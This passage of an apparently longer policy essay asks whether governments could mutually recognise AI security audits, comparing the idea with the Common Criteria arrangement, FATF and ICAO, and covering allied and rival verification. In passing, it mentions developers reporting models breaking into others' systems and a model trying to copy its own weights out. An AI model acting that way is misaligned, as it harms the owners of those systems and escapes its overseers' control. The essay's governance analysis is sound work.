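The second law, SB 813, directs the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI models and systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. If the state examines applicants' technical skill, the framework would be the nearest American counterpart to the way a CCRA certification body licenses its laboratories. The law's stated purpose is to check compliance with state law, and it is unclear how much that will include protecting model weights.

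Neither law sets up a body that reviews individual audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a national "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body would do much of what certification bodies do under the CCRA, but other countries would still need a reason to trust it.

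### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board.

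The external auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, but the accord mainly concerns what a model might do to others. The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including its potential use in cyberattacks and in biological or chemical threats. They should also prevent models from breaking into other people's systems, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently reported such break-ins in some form. The listed aims don't include protecting the weights from theft. The two problems overlap when a model tries to copy itself out, but an auditor could follow the accord closely without checking who has access to the data centre.

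Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. For now, two companies could satisfy it with audits that have almost nothing in common. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements and doesn't commit the US government to vouch for the results abroad. The companies have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, and they might use those meetings to adopt a shared security standard. If all the main American developers followed it, that standard would be an obvious starting point for other governments.

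### Government sponsors and the institutes' network

The agencies in Illinois and California can't vouch for audits to foreign governments as a CCRA member does for its certificates, because the US Constitution requires a state to get Congress's consent before making an agreement with a foreign power. A federal agency would have to sponsor the audits.

The federal government has made the most progress on access to models. Under an executive order from June 2026, it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials can learn a lot about a model's abilities in that time without learning how well the company protects its weights.

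The most likely sponsors are the national institutes that several governments have set up to test AI. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, which signed the CCRA's text in 2000. The British one has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. Both have staff who understand advanced models and work with the companies that make them. Inspecting those companies' security would be a different job, and the institutes would probably need help from the agencies that already run Common Criteria schemes.

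These institutes also have the closest thing to a peer network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Seven of the ten are authorising members of the CCRA, so their governments have experience of assessing foreign certifiers, although usually in an agency other than the AI institute.

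Members of the network have run several joint exercises, testing the same AI models and comparing results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. One aim was to learn how differences in language and test set-up affect the results. In this respect the network is ahead of the CCRA, which seems to have no public counterpart.

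The network compares methods for testing models, but its members don't assess each other's competence against fixed requirements, and none has promised to accept another's findings. Joint testing is also easier to arrange than a data centre inspection, because a developer can give ten institutes access to the same model over the internet. Foreign experts would have to visit a data centre to check it, and both the developer and its government would have to let them in.

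## Whether states could rely on each other's AI auditors

Peer assessment of AI auditors could serve two purposes. Allies such as Canada and Japan might use it to avoid auditing the same companies several times. Rivals such as the United States and China might use it to get assurance that the other side is keeping a treaty on AI development. An ally mainly has to worry that a foreign auditor is careless, whereas a rival has to worry that the auditor is lying on its government's orders. CCRA assessments are much better at finding carelessness than at finding this kind of deception.

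### What allies would save

Suppose each of the ten founding members of the international network of AI institutes wanted a yearly security audit of each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. The companies would undergo 60 audits a year if no member recognised another's, but only six if the other nine members relied on American audits. Fewer audits would save money, but the larger benefit may be to security, because every audit team learns where a company's defences are weak, and ten teams per company would give a foreign spy more people to recruit from than one team would.

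Hardly any of this duplication exists yet, because most allies haven't begun the work they would be agreeing to share. Vendors were already paying for repeat evaluations when governments negotiated the CCRA, whereas the Illinois audits don't start until 2028 and cover security indirectly.

States also disagree on which companies their rules should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares twenty sets of rules, including those of the European Union, South Korea and Singapore. The rules deal with much the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of the jurisdictions define which models their rules cover. The EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself, while the other fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A developer could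 therefore fall under the rules in South Korea but not in Singapore, and Singapore would then have no audit for South Korea to recognise.

Two allies could start without waiting for everyone else. France and Germany did this for two national cybersecurity certificates, the French CSPN and the German BSZ, through the *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement* between their cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI. Like CCRA members, the two agencies only "plan to cooperate". Two governments that trust each other's experts could probably draft something similar for AI audits fairly quickly, once both had audits to recognise.

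Allies could also use the existing agreements under which national accreditation bodies recognise each other's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that rates countries, counts membership of such an agreement as one sign that a country can cooperate across borders on AI. Membership is weak evidence about security, because accreditation establishes only general competence.

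### What rivals would need

A treaty between rivals would probably cover what companies build and release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test future models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely.

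Security audits fit badly into such a treaty. The highest security levels exist to keep out a hostile state's spies, so an American laboratory reaches them only if Chinese intelligence can't get in. A Chinese assessor who found a gap in the defences would have good reason to report it to Beijing and leave it out of the assessment. The two governments may share an interest in keeping model weights away from terrorists, but that requires less security, and each could mostly be left to provide it for its own reasons.

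Checks on a rival also have to withstand far more effort to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around them. A government with that budget could easily produce two convincing audit files. Yet Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

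Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Peer assessment could help only with declared uses. Foreign experts could read perfect records from three declared laboratories without learning anything about an undeclared fourth on a military base.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home. Peer assessment might fill this gap, because examining a foreign authority's enforcement is close to what CCRA assessors do when they examine a certification body.

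### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main published proposal for checking governments' oversight of AI. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. A country would pass if it had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. In one version, the country's regulator would license advanced models, the firms that train them and large data centres, and would require good security for a licence.

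Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold advanced chips from those countries. By contrast, a CCRA member whose scheme lost its status could send its vendors to another member's scheme.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing an offender usually hurts the states that do it, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Under their rule, a state that failed to restrict trade with an offender would risk its own certificate. They concede that the departure of a large market could set off a chain of departures. This is a serious weakness for AI, because if the United States left, most of the leading developers would leave with it.

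Inspections were kept in national hands to protect industrial secrets. International inspectors who examined the most advanced firms would probably learn techniques that other countries want, whereas a domestic regulator can do the same work without that knowledge leaving the country. Peer assessment of auditors has the same advantage, because foreign experts can visit the auditor's office and read its written work without entering the place where the model weights are stored.

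Mutual recognition also helps governments that have no experts of their own. Ethiopia could accept a foreign AI audit just as it accepts a German firewall certificate. Trager and colleagues would also let a government ask the international organisation to monitor its firms directly. This would suit a country with one AI developer and no money for a regulator.

Regular visits may do more good than the verdicts they produce. An auditor who has allowed 40 employees access to a model's weights would have to justify that number to a Japanese colleague, who might think ten was plenty. After a few such arguments, the two countries' auditors would probably make more similar decisions. For electrical products, the International Electrotechnical Commission already combines peer reviews of its certifiers with a ban on duplicate testing, according to Trager and colleagues.

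### Three laboratories on each side

The CCRA saves work partly because assessors read a few files and draw conclusions about hundreds. AI has too few companies for that. Suppose two states have three AI laboratories each, and each state sends a team to read two of the other's audit files. The table compares this with a CCRA scheme of average size, using the certificate records that the Czech researchers downloaded.

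| | Average CCRA scheme | State with three AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates or current audits | about 315 | 3 |
| Share that two files cover | 0.6% | 67% |
| Further files needed to cover everything | 313 | 1 |

If one of the three audits is seriously flawed, a team that picks two at random has a 67% chance of reading the flawed one. That chance is much higher than in the CCRA, but only because the team has looked at most of the country's AI industry and skipped just one audit.

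Peer assessment would still save work if the assessment team trusted the audit files. If a full audit takes 200 working days and a foreign expert can review its file in ten, reviewing all three files would take 30 days, compared with 600 for repeating the audits. An ally could reasonably accept the file review, but a rival would want to repeat the important tests. If this took half as long as a full audit, repeating them at two laboratories would take 200 days and put foreign testers inside both, so the rival would be checking the laboratories as well as their auditors.

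Because there would be few AI audits, any finding would also be easier to trace to particular companies. A CCRA team can report that certifiers accepted weak answers, and the report won't cast doubt on any particular product. If a team reads two of three AI audits and reports the same problem, investors and competitors can guess which companies were involved. Those companies would then press their government to dispute the report.

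If three developers each hire a different audit firm, as the Illinois law allows, assessors who read two of the audit files learn nothing about the third firm's work. No public body yet reviews all three developers' audits, but one that did would give foreign assessors a single organisation to judge, much as a certification body does in the CCRA.

If only two states rely on each other's AI auditors, each has to assess the other. If one reports serious problems, the other might retaliate in its own report, or the two might agree to be lenient. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, India and Malaysia could assess Qatar without expecting Qatar to assess them next. A larger group of allies could avoid the problem in the same way, although more countries would then learn about each laboratory's defences.

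It would also be hard to find people with enough experience. An official who reviewed all three audits every year would have seen six after two years, the minimum experience the CCRA requires of its assessors. Six audits of the same three companies are not much practice for judging a foreign auditor. Allies could help by letting each other's officials observe audits.

### Stronger consequences in finance and aviation

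Other systems also assess national authorities, and in those systems a bad result leads to more than a committee discussion. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing and has countries evaluate each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety.

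| | CCRA | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors judge | A certification body | A country's controls on illicit finance | A country's oversight of aviation |
| Cycle | At most five years | Six years, after earlier rounds of ten years on average | Continuous monitoring, which began to replace the earlier audits in 2011 |
| Publication | Normally none | Public report, and lists of countries with weak controls | Each country's level of compliance |
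| After a bad result | Six months to respond, then a unanimous decision | Three years to act, with possible listing | Other countries can keep out its airlines |

The FATF evaluates results as well as laws. Its assessors look for 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve, so a country can't pass if it has good laws but doesn't follow them. In the present round, the FATF gives priority to countries with the lowest scores and the highest risks, according to its *Handout 5th Round Procedures*. The CCRA has no such rule, so its assessors could visit an excellent scheme before a poor one if the excellent scheme was due first.

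FATF evaluators are willing to give bad marks. AML Intelligence (2022) reported that in the previous round, only 43% of FATF members and 14% of members of the regional bodies modelled on it reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness. Over roughly the same period, the CCRA announced no finding against any scheme. This may be because certifying firewalls is easier than stopping money laundering, but publishing assessment results lets outsiders ask whether that explains the difference.

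These figures don't show that public listing works. A country may improve to avoid being listed or for domestic reasons, and more than half of the FATF's members still fell short after a round in which listing was possible. Listing can also do harm. Countries with little capacity have made up a disproportionate share of the FATF's "grey list", and the officials who should be fixing the problems spend their time reporting on them. A government with five people who understand AI security would soon face the same problem.

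Aviation offers somewhat better evidence that assessments reflect actual safety. Through its audit programme, USOAP, ICAO checks whether a government has put eight critical elements of safety oversight into practice, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. By the end of 2010 it had audited 93% of its member states, whose airlines carried 99% of the world's air traffic. The Flight Safety Foundation described a report that found a correlation between countries' audit scores and their accident rates. Richer countries may have both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the correlation doesn't prove that good oversight prevented accidents. Even this much evidence would be hard to get for AI audits, because a laboratory may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

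The scores have risen slowly. The world average was 61% in a report that the Flight Safety Foundation covered alongside accident data for 2012. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* gives an average of 66.3% across 185 states for activities up to 2018. Two decades of audits might bring most governments up to standard, but AI laboratories could change radically in that time.

ICAO doesn't punish anyone itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't. A CCRA member can similarly refuse certificates on its own, but an airline that loses access to American airports can't switch to another country's scheme. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended economic and social effects.

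A poor audit result can also bring help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and three other countries donated courses. The concern raised by the audit was eventually resolved, which probably did more for passengers than a ban would have. Allied states could help a weak AI auditor in the same way, at least if the problem were a lack of skill.

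### Slow visits to fast-changing laboratories

If developers had yearly audits and foreign assessors came every five years, a state with three developers would produce 15 audits between visits. Assessors who reviewed two files would cover 13% of them. A developer could also move its model weights to new data centres, replace its head of security and change auditors before the assessors returned.

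Five years is too long between assessments of AI auditors, because AI auditing is new and firms may have to change their methods as often as developers change their systems. Defenders of the CCRA's interval could reply that the team is judging the auditor, whose competence changes more slowly than the laboratory does. An auditor who checks access properly this year will probably do so next year in a different building. This would be a fair answer if AI auditing were an established profession.

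Yearly visits would not be expensive. If seven allies each received two assessors for five days a year, the visits would take 70 working days. This is about twice the yearly minimum for the CCRA's 18 schemes, but small compared with the cost of a single audit on the assumptions above. Combining visits with remote checks, as ICAO does, would cost even less. For 2018, *Safety Monitoring* lists 13 full audits, 15 missions to validate progress and 20 remote checks. An allied group could examine documents remotely each year and send a team at once after a theft or a change of auditor.

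### Secrets in the audit file

A good security audit describes how someone might steal a model. A foreign assessor who reads it learns where security is weakest and which employees have access, and that assessor may work for an intelligence service. A firewall vendor can sometimes correct a flaw before the product goes on sale, but a laboratory that has built its data centre around a weak network may need years to rebuild it.

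Keeping foreign inspectors out of the building therefore protects less than it seems to, because the file can reveal much of what they would have seen. For allies, the best remedy is to control how assessors read the file. They could work in a guarded room without phones, take no copies, and see serious weaknesses only after the developer had fixed them. They would also need a fixed list of what the host must never remove from the file, such as the auditor's reasoning and the tests that failed.

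None of this would satisfy a state hosting a rival's assessors, because it would expect them to remember what they read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while protecting both parties' most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could do this. For example, a device that both sides had examined might confirm that a data centre ran only the declared work and report nothing else.

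Trager and colleagues warn that experts may need to know the most advanced methods to set useful limits on AI training, and that the limits may then reveal some of that knowledge. As a partial solution, they propose letting a state recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons. Allies might accept such a standard, but rivals would suspect a trick.

### An exception that covers everything

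CCRA members can refuse to rely on certificates for classified uses and still recognize each other's certificates for ordinary firewalls. A similar exception in an agreement on AI audits might leave allies with very little to recognize. Governments could plausibly argue that every advanced laboratory matters to national security, either because the armed forces use its models or because a thief could turn them into weapons.

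Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem by covering only civilian AI and excluding systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes. This works if the military has its own laboratory, but not if one company trains a model in one data centre and sells it to both hospitals and the air force, because the same guards and networks then protect both uses.

Allies could define the exception by place or contract. A company might keep a classified project in a separate building that foreign assessors never learn about, while the audit of the main data centre stayed within the agreement. The government would have to declare each exception in writing, and its partners would stop relying on the audit for whatever that exception covered. A state could still exempt too much, but its allies would see how little the agreement covered and could decide whether to keep it.

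No exception of this kind would be safe for rivals. Each side most wants to rule out secret military projects, and a treaty that allowed them would mainly restrain companies that were not hiding anything.

### Consent and national favourites

A CCRA member can stop an assessment midway, and other members may never see the findings. The remedy is to make the consequences of stopping at least as serious as those of failing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural breach in itself. Allies could use a milder rule and stop recognising a country's audits until a team completes its visit. Assessors could also send home a short account of their findings each evening, so that the findings from the first two days would be kept if the visit ended on the third.

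Stronger rules wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Even in aviation, ten ICAO activities between 2022 and 2024 were postponed at governments' request, despite efforts to discourage this, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*.

A government may also want its auditors to be lenient with a national champion. This temptation is probably stronger for AI than for firewalls, because a country may have only one serious AI developer and may have invested in it or bought its services. If a strict audit kept that company out of foreign markets, no other domestic company would benefit.

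A company's home government has more to lose from a lenient security audit than foreign governments do. If a spy steals the model weights, the home country loses its lead in AI as well as its company's investment. Security is therefore a better subject for mutual recognition than most, because the state that could cheat has its own reasons to want an honest audit. That state might still hide bad findings from its partners, so assessors should check that the audit report they read is the same one the government received.

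A treaty that limits AI development gives a government the opposite incentive, because it gains an advantage over the other side if one of its companies breaks the limits undetected. Peer assessors reviewing a national authority would be judging auditors whose own government benefits when they miss a violation.

### The countries outside the arrangement

Neither China nor Russia belongs to the CCRA, so its record provides almost no evidence about whether the leading AI rivals could rely on each other. However, India and Pakistan both belong, and Pakistan is expected to recognise Indian certificates for ordinary commercial products. This is some evidence that hostile governments can share a technical system when little is at stake.

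Aviation offers the best reply to this objection. China accepts foreign flight crew licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and ICAO audits countries that are on very bad terms with each other. But all of these countries want aircraft to land safely. Trager and colleagues observe that the most powerful states have similar interests in aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but somewhat divergent interests in regulating AI. For this reason, they were unsure whether their proposed organisation should belong to the United Nations.

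The published work on auditing also assumes Western conditions. Brundage and colleagues say much of their analysis implicitly assumes developed, largely Western countries, and that extending it to China raises various challenges. For instance, an American assessor in Beijing would need to know whether a private auditor there could safely report findings that embarrassed the government.

Peer assessment between rival states could at most support stronger checks. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features built into AI chips, and two use external devices that monitor data traffic or measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. A visit to a foreign authority would fit best with the interviews, which are fairly easy to arrange but whose reliability depends on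 whether people can lie without being caught.

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶), and the three that rely on people would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³). These figures are illustrative, and the second is probably too high, because employees loyal enough to keep quiet will also tend to lie in interviews. The chip and device layers would help most against a determined state, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until there is substantial further research.

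Inspectors could visit data centres much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, although it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with records of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI. Rival states would probably learn more from these tools than from the CCRA.

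### Changes for allies and for rivals

The table lists what each group would need to change in the CCRA model.

| Part of the model | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Auditors and a public body that reviews every audit | The national authority that enforces the treaty, with direct checks on data centres |
| Timing | Yearly, and after a theft or change of auditor | Continuous monitoring and inspections at short notice |
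| Sample | Every laboratory, where there are only a few | Every declared site, plus a search for undeclared ones |
| Secrets | Supervised reading, with a list of what hosts can't remove | Tools that confirm compliance without revealing models or defences |
| Security exception | Narrow and declared in writing | None for large-scale computing that the treaty covers |
| Withdrawn consent | Recognition stops until a visit is complete | Treated as a breach |
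| Decision | A large majority, without the assessed country's vote | Each side decides, with responses agreed in advance |
| Publication | Date, assessors' countries and verdict | Confidential findings for all parties, with public notice of a breach |

Allies could write most of their column into a non-binding agreement. They would first have to choose a common security standard, and each would need a public body able to tell a good audit from a bad one. The assessors would need a wider range of skills than the CCRA demands. ICAO (2025) lists 27 auditors for the airworthiness of aircraft and 14 for accident investigation, though the same person may appear in more than one field. An AI team would need people who understood buildings, networks, chips and staff vetting, and two general experts would rarely cover all four.

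Rivals would need a treaty with consequences that both sides could carry out. If the only agreed response to finding a hidden data centre were a meeting, a state might decide that building one was worth the risk. *How to Catch a GPU* covers how to detect a violation but doesn't specify what should follow. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may get in the way before technical limits do.

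Two allies could test the basic idea before negotiating any of this. Each would let the other's experts observe one security audit at a volunteer laboratory, and both teams would write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. If the experts disagreed about whether the weights were safe, the governments would know not to rely on each other's audits yet, and roughly what to work on first.
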